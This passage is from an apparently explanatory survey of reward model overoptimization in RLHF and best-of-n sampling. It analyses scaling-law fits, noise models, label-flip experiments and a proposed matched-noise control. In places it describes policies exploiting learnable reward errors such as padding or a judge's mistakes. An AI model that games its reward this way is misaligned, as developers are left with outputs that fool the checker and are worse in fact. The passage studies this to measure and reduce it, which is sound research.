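The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted gold scores beyond the range of the data used to fit it, a test rarely applied to curve fits in machine learning. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence. When they later ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the formula accurately predicted the new gold scores with the coefficients fitted to the earlier data.

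For best-of-n, α and β both vary smoothly with the proxy's parameter count, roughly logarithmically. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fits every proxy size, and only β varies. In both cases β falls as the proxy grows. Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

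However, more than one formula can fit the data well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, and uses win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula. Because these methods have no proxy score, α and β cannot mean here what Gao and colleagues took them to mean.

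### How Gao and colleagues read the coefficients

In both methods, the proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d. With normally distributed noise, the gold score would also rise in proportion to d, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes β mostly to the extremal effect. If so, larger reward models are more robust, since β falls as they grow.

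Gao partly agreed with an online reader who doubted that Goodhart effects separate so neatly. He thought that regressional Goodhart separates cleanly when the proxy equals gold plus noise that meets the conditions of their proof, but conceded that the rest is blurry.

### What else changes α

Interpreting α requires a slope for the proxy score, but the proxy curves have no single slope. The best-of-n curves are slightly concave, and a straight line fitted them poorly. When Gao and colleagues instead fitted the proxy scores with the formulas they had used for the gold scores, the extrapolations were systematically too low. They say they are less confident in these fits and leave the behaviour of the proxy scores to future work.

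The gap also depends on the units of the proxy score. Suppose gold and noise are both normal with variance 1, so the slope of gold on proxy is 0.5. Multiplying the proxy score by about 0.42 (derived here) then best matches its predicted preferences to the gold model's probabilities. After this rescaling, the gold score rises slightly faster than the proxy score, so the gap is negative even though half the variance of the original proxy is noise. Rescaling the gold scores to variance 1 changes the gap again, by an amount that depends on their original spread. The gap can therefore measure noise only if the scale is fixed independently.

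In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gold score at d = 1, where log d is zero, rather than a slope. The ratio α/β also depends on the unit of KL divergence. Measuring the divergence in bits instead of nats raises the ratio by 0.18 without changing the curve (derived here). Two researchers using different units would therefore divide the same curve differently between regressional and extremal effects.

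The second problem comes from Gao and colleagues' own experiment with KL penalties. A penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The gap between the two scores therefore widened even though the reward model, including its errors, stayed the same. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. If it holds, the gap depends partly on how the policy was trained. Causal Goodhart would also widen the gap, for the reasons given earlier.

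For best-of-n there is a better way to use α, which avoids the proxy slope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gold gain that no reward model can beat. Let K be the KL divergence and let gold be normal under the base policy with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, a standard inequality gives

t × (gold gain) ≤ K + t²σ²/2

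Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ makes the right-hand side as small as possible:

gold gain ≤ σ√(2K) = 1.41 σd

The limit explains why d is a natural horizontal axis. A perfect proxy under best-of-n comes close to it, with a gain of about 1.3σd. Normal noise multiplies that gain by the square root of the gold-on-proxy slope, so in units where σ = 1, an α of 0.65 would imply a slope of 0.25 and a pairwise accuracy of about 67% (derived here). A developer can compare that figure with the accuracy measured on random pairs. Agreement would support the noise model near the base policy but would give no evidence about larger d.

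The constant α across reward model sizes in reinforcement learning is also hard to reconcile with the noise interpretation. Under normal noise, a more accurate reward model makes gold score rise faster with d, so α should grow as reward models improve. Gao and colleagues found better gold scores with larger proxy reward models, but in their formula the whole improvement comes from β.

### What else changes β

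Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use an identity that shows how little a best-of-n curve can reveal. Let Q(u) be the average gold score of the responses at proxy rank u, on the same scale from 0 to 1 that gave the KL formula. The average gold score of the best-of-n winner is then

∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

The factor n·u^(n−1), the density of the winner's rank, is the same for every reward model, so the reward model affects the result only through Q. If noise and extrapolation produce the same Q, they also produce the same gold curve at every n, and fitting a formula to that curve cannot distinguish them. Gui and colleagues also prove that the gold curve never has more turning points than Q. A peak in the curve therefore shows that average gold declines somewhere among the higher proxy ranks, but not why.

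Even a perfect reward model can have a positive β. If the proxy equals the gold score exactly and gold is uniformly distributed with variance 1, best-of-n gold climbs toward the maximum of 1.73 and never declines. Fitting the best-of-n formula to the values at n = 10 and n = 1,000 still gives α = 1.66 and β = 0.39 (derived here).

| n | d | True average gold | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
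| 100 | 1.90 | 1.70 | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.73 | 1.35 |

The fit is close up to n = 1,000, so a researcher might attribute the β of 0.39 to extrapolation error when there is no error of any kind. Real gold scores are not uniform, but they may also have short upper tails. Aouad and colleagues examined the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. All four distributions had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones (skewness from −0.75 to −0.22).

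The last row of the table also shows that the formula's advance prediction for n = 60,000 would have been wrong if the curve had levelled off. Its success is therefore good evidence that the decline in the data was real.

Heavy-tailed noise is harder to rule out, because the theorems in the previous section show that it can produce a real decline in gold score. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n with uniformly distributed gold and Student t noise, whose tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom decrease. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, gold turned down by n = 512 at each of the six proxy-gold correlations they tried. With 10 the results were borderline, and with 30 gold was still rising at n = 512, though in theory it must eventually fall back. A peak before n = 512 would be well inside the range that Gao and colleagues covered.

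The two explanations give different curves far beyond the peak. Under independent heavy-tailed noise, the curve flattens out as it approaches the base policy's average, whereas the quadratic formula keeps falling more steeply and crosses zero. If the quadratic formula made accurate predictions long after the peak, that would be evidence against heavy-tailed noise. Accurate predictions soon after the peak are only weak evidence, because both curves are bending down.

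### Whether gold fell below its starting value

A gold score below the base policy's average would rule out independent noise of any shape as the cause. Gao and colleagues do not say in their text whether any measured curve fell that low. They do say that the β term leads to an unbounded loss of utility in the limit of optimization, but this follows from the formula for any positive β, including the one in the table above.

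The formula implies where gold returns to its starting value. In best-of-n, this happens at twice the distance of the peak and therefore at four times the KL divergence. The divergence at n = 60,000 is 10 nats, and a quarter of that, 2.5 nats, corresponds to n = 32. If the formula is right, gold is below its starting value at n = 60,000 only for proxies whose curves peaked at about n = 32 or earlier (derived here). A curve that peaks at n = 1,000 would need tens of billions of draws to return to its starting value. In reinforcement learning, the return comes at 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence, so an experimenter would have to train far past the usual stopping point.

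Negative values would not be enough to show extrapolation, however. Gui and colleagues prove that normally distributed noise can also make best-of-n worse than random selection if its variance is largest for bad responses. In one of their simulations, the gold curve fell even though the proxy had a rank accuracy of 83%.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested the heavy-tail explanation on two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 uniformly random tokens with both models. They also had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of at most 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

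Pythia's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on texts generated by Llama, apart from a longer tail on the low side. Starling's scores on random tokens were less clear, with a slight right skew and a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues judged all three results consistent with light tails. They put more weight on the generated texts because Llama is a more realistic base policy than a random token generator. A search for high-scoring inputs did not change their conclusion.

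Part of the evidence comes from the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between each of the highest scores in a sample and the lowest score in that group. If the probability of exceeding x falls like 1/x^a, the estimate settles near 1/a as the group size varies. For light-tailed data, it drifts toward zero as the group shrinks. The estimate did not settle on the generated texts, but on random tokens it appeared to be about 0.20 for the highest scores, which for a true power law would mean a tail like 1/x⁵.

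That 0.20 is less alarming than it seems, because the estimator gives 0.21 for the top 5% of normally distributed scores with mean zero and 0.13 for the top 1% (derived here). Because the estimate uses ratios, it also depends on the zero point, which is arbitrary for reward scores. Adding two standard deviations to every score changes none of the reward model's choices but roughly halves the 0.21.

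The sample size also limits how reassuring this result is. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives a standard error of (1 + ξ)/√k for a related method, which estimates a shape parameter ξ from the k scores above a threshold. ξ is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a heavy one. The top 1% of 16,000 texts is 160 scores, which gives a standard error of about 0.08 for a light-tailed distribution. That is too few scores to reliably distinguish a light tail from one like 1/x¹⁰, where ξ is 0.1.

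Kwa and colleagues did not measure the OpenAI reward models that produced the original curves, but there is indirect evidence that those models' scores are not heavy-tailed. Under best-of-n, the winning proxy score would be 2.3 times as high at n = 60,000 as at n = 1,000 if the proxy had a 1/x⁵ tail, but only about a third higher if its scores were normal (derived here). Gao and colleagues describe their best-of-n proxy curves as slightly concave in d, which grows by only 30% over that range. Heavy-tailed scores would have made the curves bend sharply upward.

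All of these measurements are of the total score, gold plus error, while the noise models describe only the error. If gold and error are independent, measuring the total can still rule out a heavy upper tail in the error. Half of all responses have a gold score above the median m, so the total exceeds a threshold t at least half as often as the error exceeds t − m, and a heavy upper tail in the error would also appear in the total.

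The step fails without independence. Suppose a response with a dangerous mistake can have an extremely low gold score, but the reward model doesn't detect the mistake and gives the response an ordinary score. The error, which is the difference between the two scores, can then be enormous while the total score is ordinary. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a light-tailed total can hide a heavy-tailed error, but they consider this unusual and don't expect it in practice. However, their explanation for the original declines relies on dependence, so they reject the condition that would make the inference safe.

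Because the totals are light-tailed, a policy that stays very close to these base distributions cannot reach an enormous score. The theorem under which this can happen requires a heavy-tailed proxy. The light tails matter less for the shape of the gold curve, as the garbage example in the previous section showed. The measurements also cover pools of unrelated texts, whereas best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt.

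### Mathematics problems, where correctness is checkable

Mathematics problems don't need a gold model, because an answer is either right or wrong. In an informal experiment, a weak language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a classifier trained on about 15,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions chose the one it scored highest. As the number of solutions grew, the share of problems answered correctly often rose and then fell. The classifier had trained on the same kind of solutions it judged, though for different problems, so accuracy can fall even when the policy hasn't drifted from the training data.

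Gui and colleagues ran a larger version with reward models that other developers had trained. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and the easier GSM8K, and four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question included and once without it. With the question included, none of the eight curves had a statistically supported decline up to n = 256. On public data with 32 responses per prompt, which also covers other subjects, declines were rare and all occurred in code generation.

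Overoptimization under best-of-n thus seems less common for off-the-shelf reward models than the original curves suggest, at least at values of n that are practical for developers. Gold score could still fall at larger n. Gui and colleagues show that if two reward models differ only in the top fraction δ of proxy ranks, their best-of-n curves differ by at most nδ times the range of possible gold scores. A defect confined to the top 1 in 100,000 answers would therefore be almost undetectable at n = 256.

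The only clear decline came from the Tulu reward model, which scored MATH-500 answers without seeing the questions. Correctness peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by n = 256 (95% interval 3 to 9 points). Among the top 1% of answers by proxy score, correctness was 3 points below the average for the same problem. If that shortfall is not due to chance, independent noise cannot explain it.

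Gui and colleagues then masked the text of the question but kept its place in the input. The peak moved to n = 96, and the decline shrank to less than 1 point, with an interval that included zero. The reward model had no more information about the question than before, so missing information alone does not account for the failure. An input with no question is probably unlike anything in Tulu's preference data. If so, the failure was an extrapolation error caused by the format of the input, not by the answers that best-of-n selected.

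## Adding known amounts of noise

An experimenter can test for regressional Goodhart by adding a known amount of noise and checking whether the gold-score curve changes as predicted. A fitted curve alone cannot show how much of a shortfall in gold score comes from noise, because the reward model's original noise level is unknown.

Experimenters can add noise in three ways. They can flip some preference labels before training (label noise), add a new random number to the reward model's score at every query (fresh score noise), or draw one random number per response and reuse it whenever that response comes up (frozen score noise). Most published experiments flip labels, which imitates the regressional effect least faithfully of the three.

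### Fresh and frozen score noise

If the reward model scores each candidate once, fresh and frozen noise have the same effect on best-of-n. In the earlier example with 1,000 draws, where gold and noise both have variance 1, the winner averages 4.58 on the proxy and 2.29 on gold with either kind of noise.

A second query distinguishes fresh noise from frozen noise (derived here). The winner's second score averages 2.29 under fresh noise, because its lucky draw does not repeat, but is 4.58 again under frozen noise. Averaging four queries per candidate raises the winner's gold score to 2.90 if the noise is fresh and leaves it unchanged if the noise is frozen. A trained reward model is deterministic, so its own errors are frozen, and querying it again gives no new information.

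In reinforcement learning, fresh noise mostly cancels. For each response y, a basic policy-gradient algorithm moves the policy's weights by

(r + z) × ∇ log π(y|x)

where the gradient is the direction that makes y more likely. The noise z is independent of the response, and the gradient averages to zero over the policy's own responses, so the term with z averages to zero too. Fresh noise makes learning slower without changing where it leads. PPO clips and rescales its updates, so there the cancellation is only approximate.

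The same holds for rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a noisy checker by its false-positive and false-negative rates and measures its quality by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two rates and equals 0 for random guessing. If the errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, a correct answer earns on average J more than a wrong one (derived here). A checker with both error rates at 25% therefore halves the learning signal, but correct answers still earn more on average.

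Frozen noise can do harm only if the policy can learn to repeat responses whose noise happened to raise their reward. An ideal policy under a KL penalty does this, which increases its divergence. A real policy almost never writes the same long answer twice, and if every distinct text has its own independent noise, two answers that differ by one word have unrelated errors. The network then has no pattern to learn, so frozen noise should act like fresh noise until the policy collapses onto a handful of responses.

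A trained reward model's errors correlate with features such as length, which a policy can learn to produce. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), a study of models that learn from their own judgments, reports that errors that depended on the policy did substantially more harm than errors that did not, at the same overall rate. Errors that rewarded wrong answers also did much more harm than the same number of errors that penalized right ones.

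*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty reward checkers, concludes that systematic errors behave much like noise when the policy cannot turn them into reward. In one case, leaky tests for programming problems inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on held-out problems. The synthesis also reports that training with judges of at most 81% accuracy left a policy worse than it started, while judges of at least 92% accuracy improved it. Independent errors at 80% accuracy could not cause such a decline if the two error rates were equal, because J would still be about 0.6. The weaker judges probably made mistakes that the policy learned to exploit.

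### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Suppose an experimenter flips each label with probability ε, and that a response really is better than a share u of the responses it might meet. After the flips, its expected win rate is

ε + (1 − 2ε) × u

which still rises with u whenever ε is below one half. If both responses in every pair come from the same policy, the Bradley-Terry fit gives each response the score at which its predicted win rate matches its observed one. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the flips therefore squeeze the scores together but leave their order unchanged (derived here). Best-of-n picks the same winners as before.

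The result depends on how the experimenter pairs the responses. Take four responses whose true order is A, B, Y, X, and suppose nearly all comparisons are A against X, B against Y, and Y against X. With 25% of labels flipped, each of these comparisons implies a gap of log 3, or about 1.1 points. The fitted scores put A 1.1 points above X and B 2.2 points above X, so B wrongly outranks A. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not correct this. With clean labels, a few direct comparisons between A and B would be enough to rank A above B.

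Harm more often comes from finite data. Estimating u from a response's win rate to the same precision takes more comparisons after the flips, and the increase is far larger for the best and worst responses than for average ones (derived here).

| Share of labels flipped | Extra comparisons needed, average response | Extra comparisons needed, response at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2 times as many | 27 times as many |
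| 25% | 4 times as many | 77 times as many |
| 35% | 11 times as many | 256 times as many |
| 45% | 100 times as many | 2,500 times as many |

With clean labels, a response at the 99th percentile wins almost every comparison, so a few wins are very informative. Flipping some labels makes these top responses lose more often, so their wins are less informative. This matters for best-of-n, which chooses among them.

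A neural network needs fewer comparisons than the table implies because it pools evidence from similar responses. Pooling helps least where similar responses are scarce. In the earlier example with three possible responses, the worst one appears in about four of every 100 comparisons and should lose all of them. If the experimenter flips 25% of the labels, it has a 26% chance of winning at least two of the four. The two common responses meet about 48 times, and the chance that the worse of them wins at least half of those comparisons is below one in a thousand (derived here).

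Symmetric label flips affect responses unevenly. If a response should always lose, every flip involving it raises its score. The resulting error depends on both quality and coverage, so label noise adds a mix of regressional error and error that looks like the extremal effect.

### Reward models trained with and without flipped labels

If label flips acted like independent normal noise, the gold score would rise more slowly but not fall. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) trained proxies on labels from a gold model with 7 billion parameters, once with clean labels and once with 25% flipped. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters and learned from 46,000 prompts. Best-of-n ran up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats.

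With clean labels, they found overoptimization under best-of-n difficult to observe, so they used the flipped labels to make it visible when they reproduced the original scaling curves. That fits badly with the idea that flips only add regressional error. The average over the clean-label proxies hides some variation, since some of them did overoptimize, though not the one with the highest validation loss.

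Flipping labels also hurt individual proxies more than groups of them. Under best-of-n, combining five proxies improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped labels. Under PPO with flipped labels, a single proxy needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to stop the decline, which reduced performance considerably. Coste and colleagues added an arm with 35% of labels flipped to check that groups of proxies still helped, rather than to measure how the harm grows with the amount of noise.

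The five proxies differed only in their random seeds. Before PPO had moved the policy, they disagreed much more with flipped labels than with clean ones, so the flips added error on ordinary responses. When PPO optimized the average of the five scores, disagreement grew about 2.5-fold with flipped labels and almost threefold with clean ones. Because the noisy proxies started from a much higher level, their disagreement rose more in absolute terms, so the added error also grew as the policy moved away from its starting point.

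Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, ran a similar comparison with 20,000 training pairs and best-of-n sampling up to n = 405. With clean labels, the gold scores of some ordinary reward models levelled off or fell beyond about 4 nats. After the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, most reward models overoptimized more severely under both best-of-n and PPO. The researchers attribute this to heavy overfitting to the wrong labels.

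Yang and colleagues also trained reward models that had to keep the ability to generate text, which limits how far training can distort the network's internal representation. On the same flipped labels, these models reached a gold score above 1.0 with no significant decline, so the share of flipped labels does not by itself determine the size or shape of the error in the reward model. The researchers caution that random flips may not resemble real disagreement between people.

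Some experiments flip labels but don't use the flips to study Goodhart mechanisms. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) flipped 15% of labels and found lower gold scores for every algorithm it tested. *InfoRM* (2024) trained all the proxies in its simulation with 25% label noise, so the simulation has no proxy trained on clean labels for comparison.

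### Does the kind of label noise matter?

Yang Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, compared three sources of wrong labels. The first flipped labels at random, and the second drew each label from Bradley-Terry probabilities. The third added normal noise to the gold scores of both responses and labelled the response with the higher total as the winner. They adjusted each source to produce wrong labels at the same rates, from 5% to 50%. They trained a language model with 770 million parameters on summarization and dialogue, and measured how often the gold model preferred its outputs to those of the untrained policy.

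At equal error rates, the three sources did similar harm. Below an error rate of 30%, ten more percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, they lowered it by 20 to 30 points, though training still helped at 45%. This steeper decline matches the rapid growth in the number of comparisons needed as the error rate rises. Aouad and colleagues, whose noisy labels differed from the clean ones in 33.6% of pairs, also suspect that noise takes more data to average out.

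The type of noise mattered once Yang Gao and colleagues discarded pairs with similar gold-model scores. Discarding these pairs improved results when the errors came from score noise or Bradley-Terry sampling, because those errors concentrate on close pairs. It did not help against random flips, which are as likely to reverse an obvious judgment as a difficult one.

The experiment cannot separate the two Goodhart effects. It used direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model, so there is no proxy score to compare with the gold score. Each sampled response also appeared in only one pair, so fresh and frozen score noise are identical.

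### Ten reward models that take turns as the judge

The experiment by Wen and colleagues, introduced earlier, varies label noise more systematically. They trained ten reward models, each with a different share of flipped labels, which gives 90 pairs of gold and proxy models. The data were 112,400 preference pairs from eight public datasets, with 7,052 held out for validation. Every reward model started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also the policy. Best-of-n alone required about 35 million scored responses, from 2,733 prompts with 1,280 answers each.

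Wen and colleagues measured a proxy's success by dividing the gold gain from optimizing against it by the gain from optimizing against the gold model with the same settings. Accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs, predicted this ratio less well under PPO than under best-of-n, with rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.75. They attribute the difference to best-of-n being more local and stable. In a separate comparison, a moderate KL penalty raised the correlation for PPO from 0.48 to 0.67, which fits their explanation but would also fit errors that grow with distance from the base policy.

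If the errors were plain noise of uniform size, accuracy measured on the policy's own responses should have been the best predictor, but under best-of-n it wasn't. Pairs drawn from the policy gave a correlation of 0.64. Test pairs built from different parts of the gold-score ranking showed that the responses' gold rank mattered more than their source. The most predictive pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and a top response with a middling one for PPO. PPO reaches higher-ranked responses, so the proxy's accuracy there matters more.

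Under best-of-n, success on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics but only 0.24 with accuracy on code. A reward model's errors evidently vary from one kind of prompt to another. Testing five responses per prompt instead of two improved the predictions slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n.

The comparison with the normal-noise curve may be flawed. Wen and colleagues predicted the ratio of gold to proxy score, which is the slope of gold on proxy, but estimated it from normalized scores. If normalizing means giving every model's scores a standard deviation of 1, the noise model predicts the square root of that slope (derived here), which at 75% accuracy is 0.71 instead of 0.50. This mismatch would shift all the points in the same direction, so it cannot explain why pairs with similar accuracy behave differently.

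Having the two models take turns as judge also conflicts with the noise model on the raw scale. If model A's score equals model B's score plus independent noise, A's scores must vary more than B's, so B's score cannot also equal A's plus independent noise. Rescaling removes the conflict when the scores are jointly normal, but the success ratio must then be the same in both directions, because it equals the correlation between the two models' scores. Wen and colleagues found that agreement between the models was symmetric, but the success ratios showed no obvious symmetry. The errors are therefore not simply normal noise, although skewed score distributions could also cause some asymmetry.

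Results from the two gold models described earlier also show that accuracy alone cannot predict the gold-score curve. Nearly every proxy's gold score fell under the model trained with 15% flipped labels, while hardly any fell under the clean one. Each of these two models also served as a proxy for the other. Their accuracy is the same both ways, because agreement between two models does not depend on which one counts as correct, yet the two curves differ.

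The design also hides errors that all ten models share. The models started from the same network, and their flipped labels overlapped. If the labels had been flipped independently, the datasets with 5% and 15% flipped would have disagreed on 18.5% of the pairs instead of 10%.

A mistake shared by the gold and proxy models can make the proxy look better than it is, and no amount of optimization would reveal it. Suppose true quality has variance 1, the shared mistake has variance 0.5, and the proxy's own error has variance 0.5, all independent and normal. The proxy then has 83% accuracy and a slope of 0.75 when measured against the gold model, but 75% accuracy and a slope of 0.5 when measured against true quality (derived here).

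Wen and colleagues tried to make the models less alike. In one test they used models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and in another they varied the amount of training data. Accuracy predicted success much less well in the second test. They suggest this may be because those models were so similar. The datasets overlapped here too, since each model trained on all of the previous model's data plus another tenth of the dataset. They also tested public reward models with best-of-32 sampling and used GPT-4o to judge the results. Accuracy and quality were positively related, but models with similar accuracy still gave different results.

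### The matched-noise control

A more direct test would compare the unmodified trained proxy with an artificial one, whose score is the gold score plus independent noise that stays fixed for each response. The amount of noise is chosen so that both proxies order random pairs of base-policy responses equally accurately. Running the same best-of-n on the same responses with each proxy would then show how much of the trained proxy's shortfall can be explained by noise of that size.

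If gold scores are roughly normal within a prompt, the accuracy formula given earlier fixes the amount:

standard deviation of noise = standard deviation of gold × tan(π × (1 − accuracy))

At 75% accuracy the noise and the gold reward have equal standard deviations, and at 70% the noise's must be 1.38 times as large as gold's. Yang Gao and colleagues inadvertently tested this rule when they used trial and error to find the noise level that would produce each error rate. Dividing their noise level by the tangent of π times the error rate should give the same standard deviation of gold every time (derived here).

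| Rate of wrong labels | Noise found by search, summaries | Implied gold standard deviation | Noise found by search, dialogue | Implied gold standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.34 | 2.15 | 0.18 | 1.14 |
| 15% | 1.09 | 2.14 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| 25% | 2.15 | 2.15 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 35% | 4.05 | 2.06 | 2.49 | 1.27 |
| 45% | 13.0 | 2.06 | 8.75 | 1.39 |

The rule works almost perfectly for summaries. For dialogue the implied value rises, which suggests that those pairs include more near-ties and more large gaps than a normal distribution would produce. An experimenter should therefore use the rule as a first guess and then adjust the noise until the accuracies match.

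The test pairs need clean labels. If 25% of the labels are flipped, a proxy that is right 80% of the time will appear right only 65% of the time, and the control will get far too much noise. Matching each prompt separately also matters, because accuracy varied so much by subject in Wen and colleagues' results.

The control takes little extra compute. Coste and colleagues used about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They then sorted each prompt's answers by proxy score and used that one pool to compute the average gold score of the best-of-n winner for every n. The control only has to add noise to the same answers' gold scores and re-sort them. Repeating this with many noise draws gives a range of curves to compare with the trained proxy's curve.

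For the curved reward from the earlier section, the control could show that matched noise explains almost none of the loss. That proxy orders 99.1% of random pairs correctly, so the matched noise is tiny, and the control's gold score stays close to the maximum possible value of 1.13 at both n = 1,000 and n = 60,000 (derived here). The proxy's gold scores are 0.35 at n = 1,000 and −0.9 at n = 60,000.

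Errors with heavier tails than normal noise could produce a decline in gold score at the same accuracy. In a variant of the control that avoids choosing a noise distribution, the experimenter fits a straight line that predicts the proxy score from the gold score, then shuffles the leftover errors among responses to the same prompt. The shuffled errors keep their sizes, including any extreme ones, but lose their connection to particular responses. If the trained proxy's gold curve falls clearly below the curve for the shuffled proxy, that connection caused the difference.

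No published study appears to have run either version with a trained reward model. Kwa and colleagues and Gui and colleagues simulated gold scores and noise without matching them to a trained proxy, and Yang Gao and colleagues used score noise only to create labels. This is surprising, since any experiment that uses a gold model already produces the data needed.

A gap between the trained proxy and its control would not show what causes the dependence. Wahi compares two proxies on a small set of outputs, both with a largest error of 0.9. One overrates rare, poor outputs, and the other overrates a common one. Reweighting toward outputs that the first proxy scored highly raised true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67 before it fell to 0.40. With the second proxy, true reward declined from the start, under both reweighting and best-of-n. True reward could fall below that of a matched control with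 either proxy, but thin coverage could explain the shortfall only for the first.

The control also works poorly for reinforcement learning. Independent frozen noise gives the policy no pattern to learn, so the artificial proxy would do little harm, and the experimenter would attribute nearly all of the trained proxy's loss to something other than noise. Equally accurate proxies can also train a policy at different speeds. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores varied little improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. Under PPO, the two proxies would need the same spread of scores as well as the same accuracy, and even then their curves could differ simply because the trained proxy's errors are learnable.

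## Comparing errors on the training distribution and on the optimized policy's outputs

A reward model usually makes larger errors on the optimized policy's outputs than on ordinary responses. Noise alone produces the same result, so the difference is evidence of extrapolation only if the responses being compared have equal proxy scores.

### Why selection makes errors look larger

Suppose the error, defined as the proxy score minus the gold score, is independent of the gold score. Within each group of base-policy responses that share a gold score, those with larger errors have higher proxy scores, so selection gives them more weight and the group's average error rises or stays the same. All groups start with the same average error, so the overall average cannot fall (derived here). This mirrors the earlier argument that independent noise cannot push gold below the base policy's average.

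In the running example, where gold and noise both have variance 1, the average error is 0 on base-policy responses and 2.29 on the best of 1,000. The error grows because best-of-n selects for responses whose proxy scores are too high, not because the reward model has become less reliable. The growth also depends on units, as the gap between proxy and gold slopes did earlier. Halving every proxy score brings the average error on the selected responses back to 0.

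Pairwise accuracy doesn't depend on units but depends heavily on which responses the experimenter pairs. The next table uses the same noisy reward throughout (derived here).

| Pair of responses to the same prompt | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two base-policy responses | 75% |
| Two best-of-1,000 winners, from separate sets of draws | 61% |
| A best-of-1,000 winner and a base-policy response | 97% |

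Accuracy falls to 61% among winners because they all have high proxy scores, and small differences in score are weak evidence of differences in quality. It rises to 97% when a winner is compared with an ordinary response because the gap in quality is usually large. Neither figure is evidence for or against extrapolation.

### Holding the proxy score fixed

The remedy follows from a property of every method that only reweights base-policy responses according to their proxy scores. For a fixed prompt x, write such a method as

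π′(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × w(r̂(x, y))

where w is any function of the proxy score, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. All responses with a proxy score of c have the same weight, w(c). Restricting attention to those responses means dividing by their total probability, and w(c) then cancels:

P′(r | r̂ = c, x) = P₀(r | r̂ = c, x)

An optimization method that reweights responses based only on their proxy scores changes how often a score of c occurs, but not how good the responses with that score are. Best-of-n does this by giving each response a weight of n·u^(n−1), where u is its proxy rank as a fraction between 0 and 1. The ideal policy under a KL penalty does it with weights proportional to exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is the proxy score and β is the penalty coefficient.

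An experimenter can therefore predict the average gold score of best-of-n without running it, by sampling the base policy and applying the earlier formula that averages gold scores over proxy ranks. A mismatch between the prediction and the measured result would point to a bug or sampling error. Comparing base samples with best-of-n winners at equal proxy score cannot separate the two Goodhart effects, because both sets of responses have the same average gold score there whichever effect is at work.

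Reinforcement learning can change the average gold score at a given proxy score because it can change the mix of responses that share that proxy score. Suppose half of the base policy's responses with a proxy score of 2 are informative, with a gold score of 2, and half are padded, with a gold score of 0, so their average gold score is 1. If 90% of the trained policy's responses at that proxy score are padded, the average falls to 0.2. A gap between the two policies' average gold scores at the same proxy score therefore shows that the relation between proxy and gold scores has changed.

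The gap can be positive or negative. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of gold, with variance 1, a padding feature, with variance 0.5, and noise specific to each text, also with variance 0.5, all independent and normal. Best-of-n selects on all three, so a 2-point gain in proxy score brings 1 point of gold. A policy cannot learn noise specific to each text, and if it raises gold and padding in proportion to their variances, the same gain in proxy score brings 1.33 points of gold (derived here). Unlearnable noise thus puts the trained policy above the base curve, while errors that are easier to learn than quality put it below. The two effects can also cancel, leaving a gap near zero. A negative gap doesn't establish an extremal effect, because the preference data may have contained plenty of padded answers.

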